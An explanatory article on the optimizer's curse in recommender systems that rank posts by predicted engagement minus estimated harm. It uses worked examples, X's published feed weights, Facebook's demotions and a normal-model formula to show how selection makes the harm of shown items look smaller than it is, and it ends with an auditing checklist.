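# The optimizer's curse in systems that rank by engagement minus estimated harm

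## What goes wrong when a system maximises engagement minus estimated harm

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the best estimate to turn out worse than its estimate. It appears wherever someone chooses the most favourable of several uncertain estimates, because that estimate is favourable partly through merit and partly through luck. A recommender system, the software that decides which posts, videos or films a person sees, makes such a choice every time it fills a screen. Some recommenders rank items by predicted engagement minus a penalty for estimated harm. Underestimating an item's harm raises its rank in these systems, so the items people see tend to have penalties that are too small, even when the harm estimates are right on average across the whole catalogue.

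### The score and its terms

Engagement means the responses a platform can count, such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing time. A ranker has to predict them before it shows anything. According to *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), Instagram Feed scores each candidate post by a weighted sum of engagement predictions, and its late-stage ranker does this for a few hundred candidates per request.

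A system that also tries to avoid harm subtracts a second term:

S = e − λĥ

The system ranks items by the score e − λĥ, where e is an item's predicted engagement (in reinforcement learning, its predicted reward) and ĥ is the estimated harm of showing it. The harm weight λ is how many units of predicted engagement the system gives up to avoid one unit of estimated harm. With λ = 2, a post with predicted engagement 3 and estimated harm 0.5 scores 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2.

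*First, do no harm* (Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes RankAid, a method for re-ranking films for people at risk of suicide. RankAid starts with a film's predicted relevance, between 0 and 1. It subtracts the film's risk multiplied by the viewer's current vulnerability and an adjustable weight, and adds a similar bonus for films likely to comfort the viewer. For any one viewer, the weight times the vulnerability corresponds to λ. A language model estimated each film's risk from its title, synopsis and tags, giving *Copycat* 0.70 and *Toy Story* 0.05. At the starting weight of 0.2 and maximum vulnerability, the penalties are 0.14 and 0.01.

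In simulation, RankAid cut the share of harmful films in the top ten from 9.2% to zero for highly vulnerable viewers. But the same language model supplied both the risk figures and the "harmful" labels used to evaluate the result. If the model missed a film's danger, that film would have counted as safe in both the ranking and the evaluation. Other research rankers have the same form with more terms. *CoSimRec* (2026), a simulator of coordinated posting campaigns, subtracts four separately weighted penalties, including one for synchronised posting and one for low credibility.

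An item's true harm, h, is the harm it causes if shown. The error in the system's estimate, ĥ, is ε = ĥ − h, so a negative error means that the system has underestimated the harm. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero for items of any given true harm. For example, among all posts whose true harm is 0.5, the overestimates and underestimates cancel. A calibrated estimate, by contrast, equals the average true harm of the items that receive it, and selection affects it differently.

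### Two posts, worked by hand

Suppose two posts have equal predicted engagement and a true harm of 0.5 each. The harm model gives each post an estimate of 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance, independently of the other. Both estimates are unbiased because they average to the true harm. Since engagement is equal, the system shows whichever post has the lower harm estimate. The two estimates can combine in four equally likely ways.

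| Estimate, post A | Estimate, post B | Estimate of the chosen post | True harm of the chosen post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | | **0.45** | **0.5** |

The chosen post has an estimate of 0.4 three times in four, so its estimated harm averages 0.45, which is 0.05 below its true harm of 0.5. With λ = 2, the system subtracts an average penalty of 0.9 instead of the 1.0 that the true harm warrants. This bias comes from choosing between the posts, since the estimate for each post was unbiased before the choice. The rejected post's estimate averages 0.55, so the errors cancel over both posts, and an auditor who checked the harm model on a random sample of all posts would find nothing wrong with it.

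The example reverses one in Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which has values to maximise rather than harms to minimise. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints it along with their other cases. Smith and Winkler point out that the result depends on how the errors are correlated. If both posts always receive the same error, perhaps because the model is wrong about a topic they share, the chosen estimate is 0.4 half the time and 0.6 half the time, so the underestimate averages out to zero. If the errors always point in opposite directions, one post always gets 0.4 and wins, and the underestimate doubles to 0.1.

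The more candidates a system chooses from, the more it tends to underestimate the harm of the one it picks. Smith and Winkler calculated the size of this effect for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. Applied to harm, their results put the lowest of two estimates an average of 0.56 standard deviations below the true value, the lowest of three 0.85 below, and the lowest of ten 1.54 below. Real differences between the options reduce the effect. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the choice is correct 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error. A system can therefore pick the right item in most cases and still substantially underestimate its harm.

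None of this needs a normal distribution, or independence. Ben-Haim gives a short proof for values that carries over to the penalised score. Let c be the item that wins on S = e − λĥ, and let b be the item that would win if the system knew the true harms, the one with the highest e − λh. Because c won, its estimated score is at least as high as b's. Because b is truly best, c's score with true harm is at most as high as b's. Subtracting the second comparison from the first cancels the engagement terms and leaves

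λ(h_c − ĥ_c) ≥ λ(h_b − ĥ_b)

Engagement and true harm alone determine which item is b. So if the errors average zero for any values of engagement and true harm, the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the penalty shortfall on the chosen item, must therefore average zero or more. That average is strictly positive if the errors sometimes give another item a higher estimated score than b. The proof gives the sign of the average shortfall but not its size, which depends on the spread of the errors and on how selective the system is.

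The optimizer's curse can arise even with a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) is about loops in which a language model proposes changes and keeps those that measure well. In one of its cases, a single proposed change makes things worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. The measurement is right on average, but the loop accepts the change only when noise pushes the measured effect above zero. When the change is accepted, the measurement overstates its effect by about 1.53 standard deviations on average. A feed that shows any post whose score is above a fixed threshold selects in the same way.

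### What the argument claims and does not claim

Averaged over the items the system chose, the penalty it applied (λĥ) is smaller than the penalty its own harm weight required for their actual harm (λh). The chosen items are not necessarily more harmful than average, and are often less harmful.

A small change to the example shows that the harm term can reduce harm even when the system underestimates the harm of what it shows. Let post A have a true harm of 0.5 and post B a true harm of 0.3, again with equal engagement, and let each estimate independently be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal chance. Post A wins only when its estimate is 0.3 and B's is 0.5, which happens in one case in four. The chosen post then has an average true harm of 0.35, compared with 0.4 if the system chose at random. Its estimated harm averages 0.25, which is 0.10 too low.

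If an audit of a feed finds that the posts shown are more harmful than estimated, that does not establish that the harm model is biased. Transport economists have debated the same problem in public works, which tend to cost more than forecast. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and his associates took the overruns as evidence that promoters misrepresent their costs, because honest errors would scatter around zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, answered that honest errors scatter around zero across all proposals, but the public sees only the projects that get built. If planners favour projects that look cheap, the built ones will overrun on average even without deception. They add that there is substantial evidence of deception too, but the overruns alone cannot prove it.

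Eliasson and Fosgerau also defended selection by noisy estimates. In their model, the projects that planners select have a higher average payoff than a random project, however noisy the forecasts. They illustrated this with 461 road and rail proposals for the Swedish transport plan of 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added simulated errors, and picked the 100 proposals with the best apparent benefit-cost ratio. These picks greatly outperformed random selection even when the errors were large. This was a simulation, because the actual costs of unbuilt projects can't be observed, but the reasoning is general enough to be relevant here.

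When the optimizer's curse is applied to this kind of ranking, the payoff corresponds to e − λh, which combines engagement and harm, and not to harm alone. If harmful posts also attract more engagement, the chosen posts may well be more harmful than average. That would be because of the engagement term, and it could happen even with perfect harm estimates.

The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a similar distinction for decision trees in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). He says that choosing the option that looks better is sensible, but the forecast goes wrong when the analyst adds up the estimates for the chosen options and believes the total. This is only partly reassuring for a harm penalty, because errors that differ between kinds of items can also change the ranking.

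### Where the idea comes from

An early account came from three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who in 1971 considered companies bidding for drilling rights on tracts whose yield nobody knew. The highest bidder tends to be one that has overvalued the tract, so even a company whose estimates are correct on average will find them too high for the tracts it wins. Economists call this the winner's curse. *On Competitive Bidding* put the hypothesis into a formal model and found that it held well beyond oil leases. The version closest to a harm penalty is an auction for a building contract, where the lowest bid wins and the winner has probably underestimated the cost of the work.

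In 1984, Harrison and March extended the idea from auctions to decisions in general. They called the difference between a choice's actual and estimated value "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006, showed that the expected disappointment could be substantial, and proposed a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate toward a prior expectation before the options are compared.

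Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, later combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Under his "Goodhart's curse", a powerful optimiser working on a stand-in for what people want tends to choose options whose value the stand-in overestimates. The problem is much worse when some estimates are more uncertain than others. Suppose five actions are each worth $10 and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2, while five others each lose $20 and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate will probably belong to one of the losing actions, so the errors lead to a bad choice as well as an overestimate of its value.

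*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines and gives simple models of four ways, first distinguished by Scott Garrabrant, in which measures fail under optimisation. The optimizer's curse belongs to **regressional Goodhart**, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error. The paper models the measure as the goal plus random noise. Here the noise is the error in the harm estimate, ĥ = h + ε, and its sign is reversed in the score because estimated harm is subtracted. The paper treats this mechanism as unavoidable, since every inexact measure has some error to select for. A better harm model reduces the underestimate of harm but does not eliminate it. When the noise is well behaved, the items with the best scores are still good on average, but heavy-tailed errors, where a few misses are enormous, can reduce that advantage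 to almost nothing.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selecting extreme values of a measure leads to cases where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A model may be a simplification that fits ordinary cases well but fails outside them, like a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve. Or the relation itself may change past some point. For example, an anemometer can read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, and storm damage forecasts based on it will then be consistently too low. A harm model trained on everyday posts can fail in the same ways when the ranker selects posts unlike any in the model's training data. Its errors on those posts need not average zero, even if it is unbiased over ordinary posts.

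*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows how bad this can get by constructing a case in which an analyst predicts an outcome from the level of a treatment. The past treatments were random, the model is accurate and calibrated, and the analyst splits the data into separate samples. Yet optimising the treatment leads to a region with little data, where the promised outcome can be arbitrarily large and the real one is zero. The case is stylised, but the paper argues that sparse data causes much the same problem in ordinary linear regression with many variables.

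In causal Goodhart, intervening changes the relation between the measure and the goal, as when new windmills alter the wind speeds that justified building them. In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own aims exploit the measure, as posters would if they learned which words raise a harm estimate and avoided them.

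## Writing down the score and finding the errors in its harm term

Anyone auditing a ranker first needs its actual formula, because the harm estimate ĥ seldom appears in code under that name. The estimate may be spread over several predictions or sit in a filter outside the ranking formula. The formula may also count some harm as engagement.

### The score behind X's For You feed

X, formerly Twitter, released code for its default feed, For You, in January 2026. A model called Phoenix predicts how likely a given viewer is to take various actions on a given post. That version uses 18 such probabilities, according to *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, in the newsletter codepointer. Four are for unwelcome outcomes: the viewer reports the post, blocks its author, mutes the author, or taps "not interested". The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for these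 four, and adds the results. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the formula that Twitter published in 2023 already put a high weight on predicted negative feedback.

The January code left out the values of the weights, as PPC Land reported at the time. X published them in a much larger release in August. Social Media Today, relying on an analysis by Truman Dickerson of Business Insider, gave −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block, against 0.5 for a like. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives the same five numbers. For following an author, Social Media Today gives a weight of 4 and Business Today gives 8. A weight of 4 is eight times that of a like, so Business Today may have printed the ratio by mistake.

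X has since changed some of the weights. Peter Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, about a release after 24 November 2026, gives weights of −55.72 for "not interested" and 0.708 for a like. The last two columns of the table use his figures to calculate the effect when the model underestimates a probability by 0.1 percentage points.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, after 24 November 2026 | Added to the score by a 0.1-point underestimate | Equivalent in like probability |
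|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | −234 | −234 | 0.234 | 33 points |
| Mute | −59 | −58.8 | 0.059 | 8.3 points |
| Not interested | −43 | −55.72 | 0.056 | 7.9 points |
| Block | −31 | −31.2 | 0.031 | 4.4 points |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | | |

All these weights are outsiders' readings of the code. An auditor should take them from X's repository, xai-org/x-algorithm, and record the version's date. By Mick's account, the weight on "not interested" changed four times between August and late November. Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* also lists one of the intermediate values, −53.07. To compare penalties over time, an auditor also needs the weight on a like. The penalty for "not interested" grew in size but fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times.

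In the notation used so far, the later version of the formula is

e = 0.708 p(like) + 4 p(follow) + 20 p(copy link) + …

λĥ = 234 p(report) + 58.8 p(mute) + 55.72 p(not interested) + 31.2 p(block)

The value of the harm weight λ depends on the unit of harm. If the unit is one expected report, λ is 234 and ĥ is p(report) + 0.25 p(mute) + 0.24 p(not interested) + 0.13 p(block). This treats four expected mutes as roughly as bad as one report. An auditor might reasonably object to including "not interested" in ĥ, since people tap it on posts that merely bore them. The term would then move to e, keeping its negative weight, and ĥ would contain only the other three.

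### What a small error is worth

A small error in predicted report probability can outweigh a large difference in like probability. If a viewer would report a post with probability 0.2% but Phoenix predicts 0.1%, the report term subtracts only 0.234 from the score when it should subtract 234 × 0.002 = 0.468. The post therefore scores 0.234 too high. With the August weights, a competing post would need another 47 percentage points of like probability to make up the difference (0.234 / 0.5 = 0.468). With a like weight of 0.708, it would need 33 points.

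*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another reading of the August code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions, and that the formula contains no count of likes or reports. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which went around after people divided 234 by 0.5, is therefore wrong. Reports are also much rarer than likes, so their probability needs a large multiplier to have any effect on the ranking. codepointer also mistakenly applied weights to counts when explaining why controversial posts survive, multiplying 10,000 likes and 100 blocks by made-up weights. Counts of past likes can still influence the predictions because, according to codepointer, Phoenix takes engagement statistics as an input.

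The rarity of reports also limits the damage, because a model can't underestimate a probability by more than the probability itself. If only one viewer in 10,000 would report a post, missing that risk entirely adds 0.023 to the score, about as much as raising the probability of a like by 3 percentage points. If one viewer in 100 would report it, missing the risk adds 2.34, more than three certain likes would add. Large underestimates are therefore possible only for posts that people really would report. Overestimates aren't limited in this way, so the errors on low-risk posts can be lopsided even if they average zero.

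The published weights don't show how large Phoenix's errors are. Measuring the errors would require X's own records of what the model predicted and what viewers then did.

### Harm estimates outside the weighted sum

X adjusts the sum before ranking posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. If the sum is negative, the ranker compresses it into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a non-negative sum. It multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.625 if the post is the author's second in the candidate list. These multipliers shrink any error along with the rest of the score, so the 0.234 from the example becomes 0.176 if the viewer does not follow the author. This matters when the post competes with one from an account the viewer follows.

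Another adjustment can lift one little-seen post by a small account to about fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed, which gives the harm penalty less influence on whether that post appears. Such posts also have few past reactions to learn from, so their harm estimates may be among the noisiest.

In the January code, a separate visibility service can also remove posts after the ranker has chosen them, and it applies stricter rules to posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. The August version selects 50 posts and shows 35, partly to leave room for these removals. Such a filter acts like an unlimited penalty above some threshold and no penalty below it. If the underlying classifier underestimates a post's harm, the whole penalty can disappear.

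Outsiders can see where this filter sits but can't fully inspect the estimates it depends on. In *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, Kumari cites TechCrunch as saying that X withheld the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X's reason was that spammers and other bad actors could use the code to get around those systems.

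A harm estimate can also lower a score by removing engagement points. Mick describes labels for posts written to bait replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the reply label, the ranker does not count predicted replies to such a post. The public code lacks one final switch, so Mick could not confirm that the rule was in use, though he thought it likely. If it is, the classifier that assigns the labels is also part of the harm estimate. A reply between people who follow each other carries a weight of 20, so if the predicted probability of such a reply is 10%, a missed label wrongly leaves 2 points in the score.

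The reverse also happens, with harm adding to e. Quoting a post has a positive weight, and codepointer points out that the model does not distinguish a quote that endorses a post from one that condemns it. Facebook had a similar problem with its "angry" reaction and finally set that reaction's weight to zero, a change that did not involve improving a harm classifier. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their level of activity did not change, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post story based on internal documents.

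### Facebook's demotions

Facebook relies more on separate models that look for likely rule violations and reduce the distribution of what they find. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* describes a system that predicts, among other things, how likely a comment is to be spammy, abusive or against policy, and should therefore be demoted. The inputs to that prediction include the chance that viewers will hide or report the comment, and signs of scams and of violent or sexual content. On X, by contrast, the predicted chance of a report is itself a term in the score. For posts from friends, Pages and groups, Meta leaves out anything flagged as violating its Community Standards before ranking begins.

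How a demotion combines with engagement decides how much an error matters. In the system that the 2021 documents describe, Facebook demoted some posts by cutting their scores in half. That is multiplication, where X subtracts, but logarithms turn one into the other. If the demotion multiplies the score by exp(−λĥ), then

ln S = ln e − λĥ

Ranking by ln S gives the same order as ranking by S, so this is the engagement-minus-harm score with ln e in place of e. Halving S subtracts ln 2, about 0.69, from ln S.

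This also explains a failure that Nieman Lab reports. A few posts had scores as high as a billion and could still appear at the top of a feed after their scores were halved. On the log scale, a billion is 20.7 and half a billion is 20.0, while an ordinary post with a score of 1,000 is at 6.9. One employee noted, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." The classifier had flagged these posts correctly, but the penalty was too weak. An auditor who finds a harmful post at the top of a feed should recalculate its score with the true harm in place of the estimate. If the post still ranks at the top, the harm weight or the form of the penalty is at fault, even if the estimate was also wrong.

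If X underestimates the probability of a report by a given amount, the error also adds the same number of points to a post's score however popular the post is. Under Facebook's rule, the error grows with popularity, because a post that the classifier misses and the rule would have halved keeps twice the score it should have. For a very popular post, that excess is very large.

### Harm that happens somewhere else

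A system can have a harm term without ever showing a harmful item. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, study a recommender that maximises

f = p_CLK − λp_H

Here p_CLK is the probability that the user picks one of the recommended items, and p_H is the probability that the user picks something harmful. They assume perfect filtering, so every recommended item is safe. Harm occurs only when the user ignores the recommendations and finds something harmful elsewhere, such as a fake news site that the platform would never recommend. Let r be the chance that an item the user finds independently is harmful. Then p_H = (1 − p_CLK)r, and substituting this into the objective gives

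f = (1 + λr)p_CLK − λr

If the user's tastes are fixed, r is the same whatever the recommender shows. Chee and colleagues prove that the objective then rises with p_CLK for any harm weight λ, so the best policy is to recommend the items the user likes most. With λ = 2 and r = 0.1, for example, raising the click probability from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the objective from 0.40 to 0.52. The harm penalty never changes which recommendations score highest. They warn that a recommender with an explicit harm penalty may therefore just maximise clicks.

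The value of r is the same for every set of recommendations, so an error in it can't favor one set over another and can't produce the optimizer's curse here. If the system uses 0.02 for r when the true value is 0.1, it forecasts too little harm but still recommends the same items. Errors in the click predictions can produce the curse. A system that picks the set with the highest predicted click probability will tend to overestimate that probability, and so underestimate how often the user goes elsewhere and meets something harmful. The harm forecast is then too low even if r is exactly right.

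The conclusion changes when recommendations shift the user's tastes. In the full model, a user's profile moves toward whatever they last chose, so r depends on what the recommender showed earlier. A policy that ignores this can do very badly. Chee and colleagues tested policies that account for these changes in taste on film ratings from MovieLens, counting films as harmful according to IMDb's parental guidelines. Their policies did up to 77% better than the baselines at combining clicks with low harm. They simulated the users' behaviour, so this result applies to their model and doesn't measure the improvement on a real platform.

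The model is a reminder to auditors that the harm from showing an item includes what the viewer later does because of it. X's four negative predictions cover only the viewer's reaction to the post and its author.

### Three kinds of error

X's report term shows how these errors combine in a single estimate. Let q be the true probability that a viewer reports a post. To compare it with harm, measure h in the same unit, so that a post with h = 0.5% is as harmful as a typical post that 0.5% of viewers would report. The estimation error then splits into three parts:

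ε = ĥ − h = u + b + (q − h)

The first part, u, is random error, the model's remaining error on this post after accounting for any pattern. The second, b, is systematic bias, the average error for the post's group, such as all posts in one language. The last part is the gap between what the model predicts, which is a report, and the harm the designer wants to avoid.

A harassing post might have h = 0.5% but circulate mainly among people who agree with it, so that only 0.3% of its viewers would report it. If the model underestimates report rates in the post's language by 0.05 percentage points on average, and underestimates this post's rate by a further 0.05 points, its estimate is 0.2%.

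| Part of the error | Size, in percentage points | Missing penalty (× 234) |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | −0.05 | 0.117 |
| Bias for the language | −0.05 | 0.117 |
| Gap between reports and harm | −0.20 | 0.468 |
| **Total** | **−0.30** | **0.702** |

At X's later weights, the missing penalty is almost as large as the score a post gets for one certain like. Two-thirds of the penalty would still be missing even if the model predicted reports perfectly.

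**Random error** is error whose direction can't be predicted from anything known about the post. It comes from limited training data and from information about the post or viewer that the model lacks. It can stay the same from one request to the next. X stores scored candidates for three minutes, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, so refreshing the feed can bring back the same scores with the same errors. The optimizer's curse concerns this kind of error because it averages zero until the system selects posts using scores that contain it.

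**Systematic bias** exists before the system selects anything, and an auditor can find it by comparing groups in a random sample. It can change the ranking only if it varies between posts. If the model underestimates every post's report probability by 0.05 points, every weighted sum rises by 0.117 and their order stays the same.

Now suppose the model underestimates harm by 0.1 points for posts in one language and overestimates it by 0.1 for posts in another. If both languages have equal numbers of posts and equal true harm, the errors average zero over the catalogue. But posts in the first language get a score advantage of 0.468 over those in the second, so they will fill most of the feed. An auditor who checks only the overall averages will find no bias in the catalogue and an underestimate among the selected posts, which looks like the optimizer's curse. Breaking the results down by language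 would show that the model needs fixing. Whether an error counts as random or systematic therefore depends partly on which groups the auditor checks.

**The gap between the prediction and the harm** is the hardest of the three to detect, because the usual test compares predicted reports with actual reports. A model can predict reports perfectly even when people report posts they merely disagree with and leave harmful ones alone. codepointer gives a reason to expect this gap on X. If a viewer has a history of engaging with controversial posts without blocking the people who posted them, the model predicts that the viewer is unlikely to block. That prediction may well be correct, but if the concern is that the post misleads or inflames the people who enjoy it, the penalty is smallest for the viewers most exposed to that harm.

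The ranker also selects on this gap, favouring posts that are more harmful than their reports suggest. If the gap averages zero at every level of engagement and true harm, it has the same effect as random error, and Ben-Haim's proof applies. There is little reason to expect that in practice, since people are less likely to report posts they enjoy. The gap will then be most negative for high-engagement posts, so their harm estimates will be too low even before the ranker chooses among them. More data on reports won't help, because the model would only get better at predicting reports instead of harm.

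### A checklist for sorting the errors

These steps apply to any system that combines engagement with a harm estimate, whether it subtracts a penalty from engagement or multiplies engagement by a penalty. For systems trained by reinforcement learning, the score in the first step is the quantity that training maximises, which is the reward minus the weighted cost.

1. Copy the formula from the version that is running, with its date, its weights and every adjustment made after the sum. A public repository may lag behind the live system or leave out settings.
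2. List everything that lowers an item's chance of appearing because of expected harm, including filters, demotions and labels that cancel engagement points. Then list the engagement terms that harmful content can raise, such as angry reactions and quotes.
3. For each harm estimate, work out how much the score rises if the estimate is too low by a plausible amount, and express this in a familiar unit such as like probability. Start with the terms where the answer is largest.
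4. Name the event that each model learned to predict and the harm that it stands for. Look for cases where the harm occurs without the event, and for cases where the event occurs without the harm. If these are common, the gap needs independent labels of harm, since no comparison with reports can reveal it.
5. Compare predictions with outcomes on items drawn at random from the candidates, separately by language, topic, type of author and age of post. A difference that persists within a group as the sample grows is systematic bias. Checking only the items that the system chose would mix this bias with the effect of selection.
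6. Retrain the model on different samples of the same data and see how much its estimate for each item varies. The variation is evidence of random error, but it will usually be too small a figure, because every copy of the model lacks the same information.
7. Check whether competing items share their errors, for example because they are all about one news event, and set the shared part aside, since it favours none of them.

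## Calculating how far harm is underestimated among selected items

Once an auditor has separated random error from systematic bias, a short formula gives the amount by which random error makes a system underestimate harm among the items it shows. Its inputs are the harm weight, three spreads, one correlation and the share of candidates that the system selects.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose that predicted engagement e, true harm h and estimation error ε are jointly normal across the candidates, with standard deviations v, τ and σ. Engagement and harm have correlation ρ. The error is independent of both and averages zero, so the harm estimate is unbiased. The normal case has an exact answer, although real errors are often not normal, particularly for rare and severe harms.

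Putting ĥ = h + ε into the score gives

S = e − λh − λε

The standard deviation of the score, s, follows from

s² = v² + λ²(τ² + σ²) − 2λρvτ

The last term reduces s when harmful items attract more engagement, because the penalty then cancels part of their engagement advantage and the scores lie closer together.

Only the third term of the score contains the error, so the covariance of ε with S is −λσ². For jointly normal quantities, the average of one changes in a straight line with the other, and the slope is the covariance divided by the other's variance. Items that score x above the average therefore have an average error of −(λσ²/s²)x. The selected items score i standard deviations above the average, which is a distance of i × s. Using that distance for x gives

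average error among selected items = −λσ²i / s

The underestimate is λσ²i/s. The penalty shortfall is λ times as large, or λ²σ²i/s.

The selection intensity i increases as the system selects a smaller share of items. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*, a paper on selection in breeding, defines it as the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the proportion selected. For the top 1%, the cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the curve's height there is 0.0267, so i is 2.67. It is 1.75 for the top 10% and 3.37 for the top 0.1%, so selecting a share a hundred times smaller less than doubles i.

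The harm weight λ sets how strongly an error in estimated harm moves an item up or down the ranking. The error spread σ is squared because a wider spread makes the errors larger and also gives them more influence over which items are selected. The score's standard deviation s is in the denominator because it includes the other sources of variation in scores. If engagement varies widely, an item can be selected for its engagement without its harm being underestimated.

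An auditor can take λ from the code and calculate i and s from the logged scores. Calculating the remaining factor, σ, requires knowing the true harm of some items.

Plant breeders use the same formula. They rank plants by an index, a weighted sum of several traits, and want to predict how much each trait will change. *Efficiency of a Constrained Linear Genomic Selection Index* gives a trait's expected gain as the selection intensity times the trait's covariance with the index, divided by the index's standard deviation. (The breeders also divide by the time between selection cycles, which has no counterpart here.) *Fully efficient, two-stage analysis of multi-environment trials* writes the result as a product of two factors, the distance that selection moves the index and the slope of the trait on the index. These are the two steps of the derivation above, with the error in the place of a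 trait. Applied to harm and engagement themselves, the rule gives

true harm of selected items, relative to average = (ρvτ − λτ²) i / s

engagement of selected items, relative to average = (v² − λρvτ) i / s

### The base case

Suppose the three spreads all equal 1, engagement and harm are uncorrelated, and the system shows the top 1% of items. Then s = √(1 + 2λ²). At λ = 1, s is 1.73 and the underestimate is 2.67 / 1.73 = 1.54. The table gives the averages for the selected items at three harm weights.

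| Harm weight λ | Engagement above average | Estimated harm below average | True harm below average | Underestimate | Penalty shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 3.08 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 3.55 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 3.55 |

Raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 2 lowers the true harm of the selected items from 1.09 below average to 1.78 below. But the gap between estimated and true harm widens by the same amount, so a dashboard that averages ĥ over the feed would show twice the true reduction at every weight.

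As λ grows, engagement has less effect on the ranking, and the underestimate approaches a limit of σ²i/√(τ² + σ²), which is 1.88 here. The penalty shortfall has no such limit because it contains another factor of λ. A higher weight also lowers the engagement of the selected items, and choosing the best weight is a separate problem.

The real reduction is half the apparent one because true harm and error have equal variances. With ρ = 0, the real share of the apparent reduction is τ²/(τ² + σ²), regardless of the harm weight or selection intensity. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same split for reward models, which are learned stand-ins for the reward a developer wants to increase. If the stand-in equals the true reward plus independent normal noise, optimising it increases the true reward and the noise in proportion to their variances.

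The true reward should therefore keep rising as the stand-in rises. The paper's experiments did not always show this, and its conclusion is that the noise broke these assumptions or that another kind of Goodhart effect was present. The same check works on a ranker. In the normal model, stricter selection always raises the average of e − λh, the score with true harm in place of the estimate. If an audit finds that this average falls as the system becomes more selective, the formula does not describe that system.

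A more accurate harm model reduces both the underestimate and the true harm of the selected items. If σ falls from 1 to 0.5 with λ = 1, the underestimate drops from 1.54 to 0.44. The true harm of the selected items falls from 1.54 below average to 1.78 below average, because the penalty acts more on harm and less on noise.

### When harmful items attract more engagement

Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.5 and the harm weight is 0.3, with the other values unchanged. The estimated harm of the selected items is then 0.28 below average, while their true harm is 0.57 above average. The dashboard would show the feed as safer than the catalogue, even though it is more harmful.

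Here s is 0.94 and i/s is 2.84, and three effects add up to this result:

1. Selecting for engagement also selects for harm, because the two are correlated. This raises true harm by 0.5 × 2.84 = 1.42.
2. The penalty on true harm lowers it by 0.3 × 2.84 = 0.85. True harm therefore ends up 0.57 above average.
3. The penalty also favours items whose harm the model underestimates. This lowers estimated harm by a further 0.85 without changing true harm, which puts estimated harm 0.28 below average.

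The selected items are more harmful than average because the harm weight is too low to offset the effect of engagement. Estimation error hides this extra harm but doesn't cause it. With perfect estimates and the same weight, the true harm of the selected items would be 0.60 above average, slightly worse than with the noisy estimates.

The selected items' true harm is above average when λ is below ρv/τ, which is 0.5 here. Their estimated harm is below average when λ is above ρvτ/(τ² + σ²), which is 0.25. Between those two weights, the dashboard shows the selected items as less harmful than average when they are actually more harmful. This range widens as σ grows and disappears when the estimates are perfect.

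| Harm weight λ | True harm, relative to average | Estimated harm, relative to average | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.33 | +1.33 | 0 |
| 0.2 | +0.85 | +0.28 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | +0.57 | −0.28 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | −0.94 | −2.83 | 1.88 |
| 2 | −1.51 | −3.53 | 2.01 |

At λ = 1 the underestimate is 1.88, compared with 1.54 in the base case, because the correlation makes s smaller. With a positive correlation, the underestimate also peaks at a finite weight, λ = v/(ρτ), which is 2 in this example. At higher weights it declines towards 1.88, while true harm continues to fall.

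Some evidence suggests that ρ is positive for many kinds of harm. *Ranking by engagement* (2023), an essay that models feeds with the same joint normal distribution, argues that engagement ranking often increases the amount of nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. It also cites a leaked Facebook analysis from 2019 in which low-quality content had significantly higher predicted engagement. The essay gives the signs of these correlations but not their sizes.

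The essay also includes contrary evidence. In 2020, researchers replaced engagement ranking with a chronological feed for three months, and the share of political content rose by 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram. Engagement ranking had apparently been showing users less political content than a chronological feed would. An auditor therefore needs a separate ρ for each kind of harm.

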